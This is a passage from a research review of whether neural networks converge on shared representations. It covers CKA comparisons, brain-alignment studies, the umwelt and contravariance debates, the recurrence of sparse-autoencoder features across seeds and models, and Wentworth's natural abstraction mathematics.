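However, untrained networks can agree without having any concepts. Two of them may both group problems that share many words, just as they may both group dark photographs. Training may replace this with agreement based on what the problems mean. The two CKA scores would then measure different kinds of agreement, and subtracting one from the other would not show how much of the trained models' agreement comes from their design.

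The trained models' score also depends heavily on the layer. In the middle layers it is 0.944, above the untrained average. Usama and Chang report 0.875 for layers before the point where a probe can first tell whether the model will answer correctly, and 0.274 for layers after it. But they also report 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274. All their models are transformers, and they examined only one token per problem, so the result may not hold for other architectures or for whole texts.

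A different measure gives nearly the opposite result. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared the directions from one item to another in 44 vision and language models. They fitted one rotation between each pair of models, then tested on new items whether, for example, the direction from "cat" to "dog" was the same in both. The average cosine between matching directions was close to zero for untrained networks, but for trained ones it was 0.91 between two language models, 0.73 between two vision models and 0.49 between a vision model and a language model.

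Those figures are for concepts, which Shang and colleagues represented by averaging over the members of a category. For individual photographs and captions, the scores were about 0.73, 0.45 and 0.30. Averaging should raise the scores somewhat, because it removes what is specific to single items.

Differences in both inputs and methods may explain why the two studies disagree about untrained networks. Shang and colleagues first rescaled the activations so that every direction counted equally. If a few surface properties, such as the length of a text, dominate an untrained network's activations, this step greatly reduces their influence. Their result is good evidence that training produces agreement that architecture alone does not. It doesn't show whether that agreement comes from the world or from shared data, because many of the 44 models learned from similar collections of human photographs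 and text.

Design still seems to affect how much trained models agree. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model's architectural family predicted its alignment with other models better than its developer or the source of its data did. Concepts that people associate with each other formed clear clusters in three of the four models, while synonyms with dissimilar spellings formed them only in Mistral. Associated words, such as "doctor" and "hospital", often occur together in text, so the pattern suggests that most of these models agree more on which words go together than on what they mean. But the sample is only four models, and models in the same family often have similar training data too.

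### How much shared data matters

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks, including image classifiers and language models, and varied what share of the training examples the two networks had in common. To vary the task without changing the data, they also made images that combined coloured shapes with digits. They trained both networks in a pair on the same images, but one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn to name the shape, digit and colour.

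Pairs of networks that shared more data or more of the task had higher CKA in nearly all the models and datasets, and the effect was strongest when both overlapped. Li and colleagues also compared the networks on unfamiliar inputs, such as photographs of house numbers for a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, because networks that agree on familiar images may not agree on others.

The experiment shows that shared examples matter. But even pairs of networks with no examples in common were trained on data from the same collection, which the same people had put together in the same way. The experiment therefore can't show how much networks would still agree if they had learned from separate sources.

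Computer-generated images come closer to a separate source of data. In *Vision CNNs Trained to Estimate Spatial Latents Learned Similar Ventral-Stream-Aligned Representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks on up to 100 million images rendered with a 3D graphics engine. Each image showed one of 548 objects in a random position and pose against a random background. They then measured how well the networks' activations predicted the responses of neurons in four areas of the primate visual system.

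On a scale from 0 to 1 for resemblance to the visual system, a network trained to name the objects' categories scored 0.412. The same design trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, scored 0.430, and a network trained only to estimate an object's distance from the camera scored 0.399. The way people frame photographs therefore can't be the main reason such networks resemble the visual system. Human choices still had some influence, because people designed the 548 objects and sorted them into familiar categories such as "apple".

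Networks trained for different targets also had very similar activations in their early and middle layers, often at least as similar as those of two networks trained for the same target from different random starting weights. Xie and colleagues offer a partial explanation, which is that a network trained only to name objects also comes to represent their pose if pose varies in the training images. They found support for this by controlling how much properties other than the target varied. This fits the world explanation well, because the variables come from the scenes and not from the labels. But these networks shared a design and a set of images, so their agreement could also be due to shared data or shared architecture.

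### Comparisons with brains

Part of the match with brains probably comes from the network's design. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) acknowledge in a footnote to *Contravariance Theory* that untrained networks with successful designs often predict brain responses substantially better than chance, though usually less well than trained ones. Training also adds to the match. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, networks that estimated distance or position more accurately also predicted neural responses better. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that the match with brain data rose during training, before task performance did. The design stays fixed during training, so it can't explain this rise by itself.

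High scores on ordinary photographs can also mislead. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which networks predicted brain responses to natural scenes well but failed on synthetic images of an unfamiliar kind. Researchers usually predict brain responses with a linear map fitted to a network's activations. If most cows in the photographs stand on grass, the map may predict the response to cows from activations that track grass, and it will then fail on a cow in a car park. Such a failure means that the original score was weak evidence that the network has a variable for cows, though the network may still have one.

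*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans. One found that the accuracy of predicting brain activity grew with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size improved accuracy by about the same amount. When Lin and colleagues then controlled for width by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width, the benefit of size shrank or even reversed. A wider model gives the linear map that predicts brain activity more activations to combine, so the predictions can improve even if the model hasn't learned more about language.

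In another of the reviewed studies, models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brain data almost as well as models trained on billions. Their predictions of text could still improve, but the match hardly did. López-Cardona and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the studies support the platonic hypothesis. That conclusion seems too strong, since the hypothesis implies that the match should keep growing as models improve. The studies do support a weaker claim, because some of the match remained after one team controlled for information about individual words and how well the model predicts the next word.

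Even a perfect match between language models and human brains would be weak evidence about the world. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that language data comes directly from people. A model may therefore resemble a brain because it learned from text that people wrote. Xie and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because their networks were not trained on text and the neurons belonged to primates looking at images.

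### Human instruments and human choices

Some critics accept that models converge but argue that they converge on the statistics of the human-scale world rather than on the world itself. They say that training data passes through two human filters. First, cameras record the wavelengths people can see, at speeds suited to human vision, and microphones record the frequencies people can hear. Second, people choose what to photograph, write down and keep. On this view, two models' training data can pass through the same filters even if the models have no training files in common.

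A filter can hide parts of the world, but it can also create correlations that don't exist there. Suppose half of all cars are red and half are old, with no connection between the two, but people photograph a car only if it is red or old. In the photographs, every new car is red and only half of the old ones are. Two networks trained on different sets of these photographs would agree that new cars are red, although only half of all new cars are.

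The best reply is that agreement caused by peculiarities of shared data should disappear as the data becomes more diverse. A network also trained on traffic camera footage and factory records would learn that new cars come in many colours. With enough sources, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, the peculiarities of each would matter less, and what remained would reflect the world. If this is right, agreement between capable models should survive as their data becomes less human, which researchers can test. Rendered scenes are a small step towards such data.

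The critics answer that satellites and scanners are also human instruments, built according to human theories and pointed at what people found interesting. They also doubt that data from every scale would fit into one scheme of concepts. For example, engineers can treat light as rays for many purposes, but ray theory predicts infinite brightness where rays focus. The actual pattern there has fringes, which only a wave description can explain. A model trained on data from all scales might therefore end up with a patchwork of concepts.

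This is a serious problem for the claim that all models approach a single representation of reality. It is less serious for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which could be true of a patchwork. The hypothesis requires minds that work at the same scale to find the same summaries, but it doesn't require the summaries for different scales to form a single system. The point about instruments is harder to answer, because nobody can train a network on data that no instrument has recorded. Researchers can, however, vary the instruments and see which concepts networks still learn.

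### Different minds, different needs

Bosch and colleagues object that even accurate minds need not agree, because organisms differ in their umwelt, the part of the world they can sense and act on. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that are invisible to people, but they don't see red. Mantis shrimps have sixteen types of photoreceptor, compared with three in people. Bosch and colleagues argue that such differences often help the animal survive and are too systematic to be errors or noise, which is what they would be if all minds were approaching one best representation. They expect minds to agree only partly, sharing representations where their needs, senses and surroundings overlap.

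By this account, today's networks resemble one another and human brains because they all have a human-like umwelt. People took the photographs used to train them, named the categories and designed the networks partly on the model of human vision. Bosch and colleagues accept that some representations may be common to all animals. For example, sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid object that blocks the way. They suggest looking for the limits of agreement by training networks with much more varied data, designs and goals.

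Yamins and Nayebi's contravariance theory is the strongest reply from the other side. Its main idea is that the harder a task is, the fewer networks of a given size can solve it, so any two that do are likely to be similar. They prove two kinds of theorem about this:

- Suppose a linear map relates two networks' activations exactly at two neighbouring layers. Then every unit that the task needs in the first of these layers has a counterpart in the other network, apart from a difference in scale. If the task requires 900 of a layer's 1,000 units, at least 90% of them match.
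- If two minimal networks for a sufficiently hard task agree up to a linear map at their last layer, the agreement extends back through the earlier layers.

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and networks is "probably inevitable", but their theorems assume that the two networks have similar layered designs, solve the same task and have few or no spare units. Large language models may have many spare units. The theorems also start from linear agreement somewhere in the network, so they explain how agreement spreads better than they explain how it arises. Because they compare networks with the same task, they don't contradict Bosch and colleagues' main point that bees and people face different tasks.

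A defender could also argue that a large enough model would learn what every species needs to know. Bosch and colleagues reply that such a model would still need a way to select what matters to each species, and that only parts of it would resemble any one species. But partial resemblance would be enough for the useful version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which only requires the human concepts to be somewhere in the model.

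### What the shared activations do

*The Concept of Representation in ML* raises the separate question of what it takes for an activation to represent anything. Many philosophers hold that a state's content depends on its function, meaning what the rest of the system uses it for. Evolution can give biological states their functions, and the philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that learning can too, so activations in a trained network could have functions. But to find out what those functions are, a researcher has to study how later parts of the network use the activations, which similarity scores don't measure.

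Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. When they removed the corresponding directions from the activations, only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers changed. The models seemed to share this information but hardly use it. However, the test would miss information stored in a nonlinear form, and the probe's advantage over guessing was small.

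Defenders of the platonic hypothesis can make the weaker claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of their data, without claiming that the models represent ultimate reality. In their July 2026 paper on representation, Landau and Keren accept that the evidence is compatible with weaker claims of this kind. Defenders of Wentworth's theory can also reply that researchers can compare "dog" with "dog or wolf at dusk" by how well each meets the natural latent conditions. Researchers would still have to intervene on the network to learn which of the two it uses.

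### Human concepts and human values

Models can agree with one another without agreeing with people. Most vision networks trained in the usual way rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, whereas people rely more on overall shape. Two such networks could both classify an image of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, while a person would see a cat.

Models can also agree when they are wrong. In Usama and Chang's study, CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. If models agreed because they understood the world, CKA should be higher on the easier problems. It was for mathematics, at 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, which resembles Yamins and Nayebi's argument about hard tasks. The overall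 gap is small, but it supports Usama and Chang's warning that convergence may reflect shared failures rather than shared truth.

Concepts such as fairness and harm are a harder case than cats. People apply them partly according to human interests, so a mind with other interests could predict the physical world well without them. It would need them to predict what people do and say, as a language model must, but learning how people use the word "fair" wouldn't make it act fairly.

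There is little direct evidence on value-laden concepts. In one study that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, Meek and colleagues fine-tuned language models on moral reasoning, or on brain scans of people making moral judgements. Neither method consistently brought the models closer to the brain data or improved their performance. This is weak evidence against a match between models and brains, because the models were small and of an older type, and brain scans are noisy.

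For these concepts, it matters in practice which explanation is right. If language models learn them from human writing, developers have some reason to expect them in any capable model trained on enough of it, but much less reason to expect them in a system that learns mainly from simulations or its own experience.

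## Whether sparse-dictionary features recur across runs and models

Similarity scores and translation maps compare two networks' representations as a whole, so neither lists the concepts the networks share. Researchers try to list these concepts with sparse autoencoders, which express activations as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. If features are natural abstractions, independent dictionaries should contain the same ones, whether the dictionaries were trained on different networks or trained separately on the same network.

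### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read concepts from single neurons, as researchers first hoped to do. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, called a direction.

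For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts' directions are 120° apart. When one concept is present, the activations point in its direction. When all three are present with equal strength, their contributions cancel out, and the activations are the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together.

A sparse autoencoder relies on this rarity. For an activation vector *x*, its encoder computes a strength for each feature *i*,

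*f*ᵢ = max(0, *e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ),

and its decoder rebuilds the activations as

*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Here *d*ᵢ is the feature's direction in the dictionary, and *e*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ and *c* are also learned. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty with weight *λ*, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features for each input. TopK, a popular variant, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* strongest features.

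Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. They chose a weak method because a stronger one might extract features that the network itself cannot access. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would recover. If they are right, independent runs should approach the same set.

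### Matches between different models

To test whether features recur, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and made a dictionary for it. For each of 4,096 features in the first dictionary, they found the feature in the second whose activity on the same text correlated most closely with its own. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. Features therefore recurred better than neurons did, as one would expect if superposition hides shared concepts. They acknowledged that two networks with the same design and data are the easiest case, but they also found features much like ones that other groups had reported in other models.

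Two features can be active on the same text and still differ in their effects. The activity of the two models' features for Arabic script correlated at 0.91, but their direct effects on next-token scores correlated at only 0.23. Much of the difference came from tokens that were already very unlikely. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the effect on the token that actually came next, features with similar activity mostly had similar effects.

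Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared models of different sizes. They also paired features by activity, then tested whether the paired features were arranged in the same way in both dictionaries. One score was the average correlation between the combinations of directions that correlate best across the two dictionaries. For middle layers of Google's 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 models, this score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. A second score, based on the distances between features, was lower at 0.195, but random pairings scored about 0.0004.

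These figures typically cover about 20% of the feature pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded to things like punctuation, pairs with no keyword in common among their five most activating tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. The random baseline shuffles only the remaining pairs, so a score above it shows that matched features are arranged alike, but not that most features have a match. Agreement varied by subject. In two small models from the open Pythia family, 24 pairs of features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled. In two Gemma models, 21 pairs for countries scored 0.39 against 0.17, a difference that could be due to chance.

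Similar features may also appear in different architectures. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared transformers with Mamba models, which are recurrent, and reported that most features are similar in the two. This is better evidence for convergence than similarity between two transformers would be, though both kinds of model learn from human text.

Some researchers avoid having to match features between dictionaries by training one dictionary on several models at once, with a single set of feature strengths that must reconstruct every model's activations. Lan and colleagues mention two such methods, crosscoders and universal sparse autoencoders. But this setup favours shared features, because one feature used for two models adds less to the sparsity penalty than two separate ones. If one model represented thunder and the other represented lightning, a joint dictionary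 might merge the two into a single feature, since they often occur together. A shared feature in a joint dictionary is therefore weaker evidence of convergence than a match between dictionaries trained separately.

### The same activations with different seeds

When researchers compare two networks, both the network and the dictionary change. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the network fixed and trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights. Both dictionaries received the same activations in the same order, and only the random seed that set their starting weights differed.

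Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the dictionary directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. When they trained nine dictionaries on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight.

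At least one of the unmatched features was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a short written explanation of it predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary responded to odd characters inside words. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary could have missed the first feature.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to a change of seed, and Paulo and Belrose note that previous studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in both runs. Those dictionaries were smaller and used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. In Paulo and Belrose's own tests, dictionaries trained with a penalty also overlapped more than TopK ones, and overlap fell as dictionary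 size or *k* increased.

In June 2026, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues published a much larger test, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature had a match in another dictionary about 75% of the time. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the dictionaries were half the size, the model was different, and a match required only similar dictionary directions.

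The stable features also mattered more to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. They deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but deleting the stable ones still damaged predictions much more. The two groups also differed in what they responded to. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable explanations and 32% of the stable ones. The features that fail to recur are thus mostly minor ones that respond to fragments of words or punctuation, which few people would have called natural abstractions.

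### Splitting, merging and dictionary size

A researcher also chooses how many features the dictionary has. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, one feature responded to base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. In a dictionary eight times as large, three features did, one mainly for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and by itself it fits the conjecture that an ideal set of features exists, since a larger dictionary would summarize that set in finer detail than a small one.

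Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger dictionaries split the features of smaller ones and also contain features the smaller ones lack. They trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Reconstruction improved if the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and got worse if the smaller dictionary already represented the same thing. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these, which responded to the phrase "make sure", had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with its closest matches in the smallest dictionary.

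Features can also merge. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination and describe the same square with "blue square" alone. The second description is sparser, so training favours it, although "blue" and "square" are the more basic concepts.

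Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder, with only 2,304 features, on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. When they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions.

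If there were a definite number of true features, the reconstruction error should fall quickly as the dictionary grows to that number and then level off. *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers looked for this bend in small networks that classify handwritten digits and did not find it. The features were easy to interpret, but most were templates for different ways of drawing a digit and could have been just clusters of similar images. The researchers presented these results as informal notes, and such small networks may be unusual.

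### Feature absorption

Sparsity can also distort a feature that looks correct. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for a word's first letter in a Gemma model. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S", but it was inactive on the word "short". A more specific feature for "short" had absorbed the general one. It was active instead, and its direction included a component for the initial S. Removing this component eliminated most of the "short" feature's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

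The penalty explains why. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Using two features adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the activations equally well with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single feature whenever one concept always comes with another.

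Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial concepts. The dictionary recovered all four exactly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only in the presence of another, even though the artificial network contained only perfectly separate directions. They then found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Many human concepts form similar hierarchies (every dog is an animal, for example), so absorption should affect many of the concepts that the natural abstraction hypothesis is about.

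Absorption is probably not the main reason features differ between seeds. Raising *k* makes a dictionary less sparse, which reduces absorption, but in Paulo and Belrose's tests it also reduced the overlap between seeds. Two dictionaries could also absorb the same concept in the same way. They would then share a feature for words that start with S except "short", which is not a natural abstraction.

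### Dictionaries for random networks

Researchers often judge features by whether a language model can explain them. One model writes a description of a feature from passages in which it is active, and another uses that description to predict where else the feature will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. In many cases, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

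A random network has learned nothing, but it still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, so a dictionary can find a feature for a word such as "dog" that a language model can easily explain. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word fresh random numbers, the explanations' scores fell to nearly chance. They also found that features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas those in random networks mostly continued to respond to one or a few. The scores did not reflect this difference.

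Scores do sometimes separate trained networks from random ones. The gap between them was larger for small models, and Bricken and colleagues had distinguished their one-layer transformer from a random one by its scores. But a high score is not enough to show that a network has learned a concept. Neither is a match between features based on activity alone, because two random networks could both have a "dog" feature that is active on exactly the same words.

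Recurrence across seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than convincing explanations do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although many features still had convincing explanations. The trained network's stable features therefore depend on something it learned in training, but they could still reflect patterns in its training text more than the structure of the world.

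### More consistent training methods

Much of the instability depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several methods on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each:

| Method | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
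| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, below which the feature stays off. It explained as much variance as TopK with *k* = 80 and had a third as many unstable features. The older penalty method was by far the most consistent but explained less of the variance. Longer training made TopK more stable, but about 8% of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

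Other researchers have changed the training more thoroughly. Fel and colleagues (2025) tie each feature to typical examples in the data, and Cho and colleagues (2025) train the dictionary on text that the model itself has generated. Sophie Wang and colleagues (2025) put the features in a fixed order, so that the first few alone must give a rough reconstruction. All three report better consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features of several runs, removed duplicates, kept those that reappeared most often and trained the result briefly. Selecting features for stability will produce stable features, so the more informative result is that the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one.

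A method can give consistent results without finding the network's own concepts. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gives practically the same directions every time it is run on the same activations, but few researchers believe that these directions correspond one by one to a network's concepts. Greater consistency removes an objection to a dictionary's features, but other evidence is needed to show that they are the network's concepts.

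### The network, the dictionary or the matching rule

When a feature found in one network does not recur in another, the networks may have learned different concepts. Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries for the same network, so their result can't show whether this happens, but it does give an upper limit for the recurrence rate between networks. If two dictionaries for one network share 42% of their features, a rate of 40% between two networks would be nearly as high as the method allows, and a rate of 10% would suggest that the networks differ. The limit applies only if the researcher uses the same method, dictionary size and matching rule in both comparisons.

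The network may also represent some concepts in a form other than separate directions. According to Lan and colleagues, earlier studies found that features for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. One dictionary might cover the circle with four features and another with six, placed at different points. Few of the features would match, even though the networks had learned the same circle. This mismatch would be evidence against the idea that every concept is a single direction, but not against convergence.

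The dictionary method can itself add structure that the network does not use, through absorption or through the choice of text. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical language model that has never read Wikipedia and a dictionary trained on its activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The dictionary would probably find a feature for Wikipedia's citation style because that helps compress the activations, even though nothing in the model's training would have led it to reserve a direction for that style. Two dictionaries could both contain the feature simply because they were trained on activations from the same articles.

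Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same matches whether they paired features one to one or matched each feature to its nearest neighbour. Chance matches are unlikely at a cosine threshold of 0.7, because two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. However, two features can be as much as 46° apart and still meet that threshold.

A more serious problem is that the rule compares features one at a time. In four dimensions, one dictionary could use the four axes and another could use four mutually perpendicular directions, each equally far from every axis. No pair would have a cosine above 0.5, so none would match, although both sets carry the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. Unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in each run.

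They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions, 20 of which they squeezed into a shared plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features for the crowded 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models. In Wentworth's theory, two natural latents over the same observables determine each other but need not use the same directions. A failure to match features one by one is therefore compatible with his theory, as long as the full set of features in one run determines the set in the other.

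### Whether features are natural latents

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether features satisfy mediation and redundancy. Searches for direct experiments on natural latents found none, but those searches did not specifically target work on sparse autoencoders. The studies of recurrence are all hypothesis-level tests.

To fill this gap, a researcher could use the passages before and after a token as the observables and a feature's activity at that token as the candidate. But nearly every feature would score very well on redundancy and very badly on mediation, because features are so rarely active. Stable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' study were active on 0.44% of tokens on average. A feature that is simply on or off at that rate has an entropy of 0.041 bits, so its redundancy error could not exceed 0.041 bits, even if neither passage gave any information about it. Knowing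 the feature could also reduce the information the two passages share by at most 0.041 bits, so its mediation error would be almost as large as a constant's.

She could avoid this problem by expressing the redundancy error as a share of the feature's entropy and by testing mediation on large groups of features together. The theory would then predict that features either passage reveals, such as those for a topic or a language, should reappear across seeds and models more often than features that depend on a single spot in the text. Gerasimov and colleagues' explanations hint at this pattern, because unstable features often respond to fragments of words. But unstable features are also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens, so each dictionary has fewer examples to learn them from. To separate the two possible causes, she would have to compare features that are active equally often.

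## Whether linear features confirmed abstraction theory

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. The standard example comes from word vectors, lists of numbers that a small network learns, one for each word. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is nearly parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so one direction roughly represents gender.

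Linear features would confirm Wentworth's theory if it had predicted them beforehand, if it explained them better than other accounts do, or if it had led researchers to look for them. One could argue that they do confirm it, because Wentworth had argued that the world has small summaries and that networks would learn them, and researchers then found concepts in networks in about the simplest form possible. Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, but anyone who accepts both the theory and the linear representation hypothesis could easily make it.

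### Storing a concept and reading it out

The weak version of the hypothesis is that networks encode many concepts as directions, and the strong version is that they encode nearly all concepts that way. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders, accepts the weak version as well supported but treats the strong one as speculative. Finding many linear concepts is poor evidence for the strong version, especially when the tools used can find only linear ones.

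Linear storage also differs from linear reading. A network stores concepts linearly if its activations are a sum of the concepts' directions. A later layer reads a concept linearly if it can recover the concept's strength with a single weighted sum of those activations. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear reading requires many more neurons than linear storage alone. If *m* is the number of concepts and at most *k* are present at once, about *k*² log *m* neurons are enough for linear reading, and the number cannot be much smaller. With an unrestricted decoder, roughly *k* log(*m*/*k*) are enough. For linear reading, ten times as many simultaneous concepts therefore need about a hundred times as many neurons, but going from a thousand possible concepts to a million only doubles the number.

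The natural latent theorems allow any decoder, so at most they imply that the information is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the further claim that networks store it in a format that takes more neurons but is easier to use.

### The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem

The one plausible route from Wentworth's mathematics to linearity goes through a theorem from the 1930s about summaries of data. A sufficient statistic is a summary that contains everything the data reveal about some unknown quantity *θ*. For independent measurements from the same distribution, the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem states that a summary can stay the same size as the data grow only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family:

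*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *θ*) = exp( *f*(*θ*) · Σ *g*(*x*ᵢ) ) × Π *h*(*x*ᵢ) / *Z*(*θ*).

Here Σ *g*(*x*ᵢ) is the summary, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms turns the exponential into a product, so the summary enters the log-probability linearly.

Coin tosses have this form, with the number of heads as the summary. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, changing one tail to a head raises the log-probability of the sequence by log₂(0.9/0.1), or 3.17 bits, however many heads there already are. A gas at a fixed temperature also has this form, with its energy *E* as the summary. The log-probability of any arrangement of the atoms is −*E*/*kT* plus a constant, so it decreases linearly as *E* rises.

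In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth extended the theorem to variables that influence one another, provided that each interacts directly with only a few others. If the summary consists of *D* numbers, and at most *k* variables screen any one variable off from the rest, fewer than *k*²*D* variables can break the exponential form. In Wentworth's example, a circuit built from one simple kind of logic gate, *k* is 6. With a summary of ten numbers, fewer than 360 variables could break the form, even in a circuit with a million variables.

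One commenter pointed out that the theorem also requires that the range of possible values not depend on *θ*. For example, if measurements are uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown maximum, the largest measurement is a sufficient statistic, even though these distributions are not an exponential family. Another commenter noticed that the theorem would be false without a smoothness assumption, since one could pack any list of numbers into a single number by interleaving their digits.

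The result led Wentworth to "expect most abstractions to mostly satisfy the exponential family form". On AXRP he called the original theorem a hint in the same direction. Exponential families are the most uncertain distributions that have given average values for certain quantities, such as the energy. He said the theorem doesn't explain why the constraints that matter should be on averages, since he could think of many other kinds.

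### From the theorem to a hidden layer

To apply the theorem to abstractions, Wentworth had to replace *θ* with the information that a system holds redundantly. This works only if the redundant information is small and the system remains sparsely connected once an observer knows that information. He had a proof of the second condition in 2022, but it turned out to be wrong. According to *Natural Abstractions*, he then put the chance that the whole statement was false at 80%. The theorem about summaries still stands, but its link to abstraction is only a conjecture.

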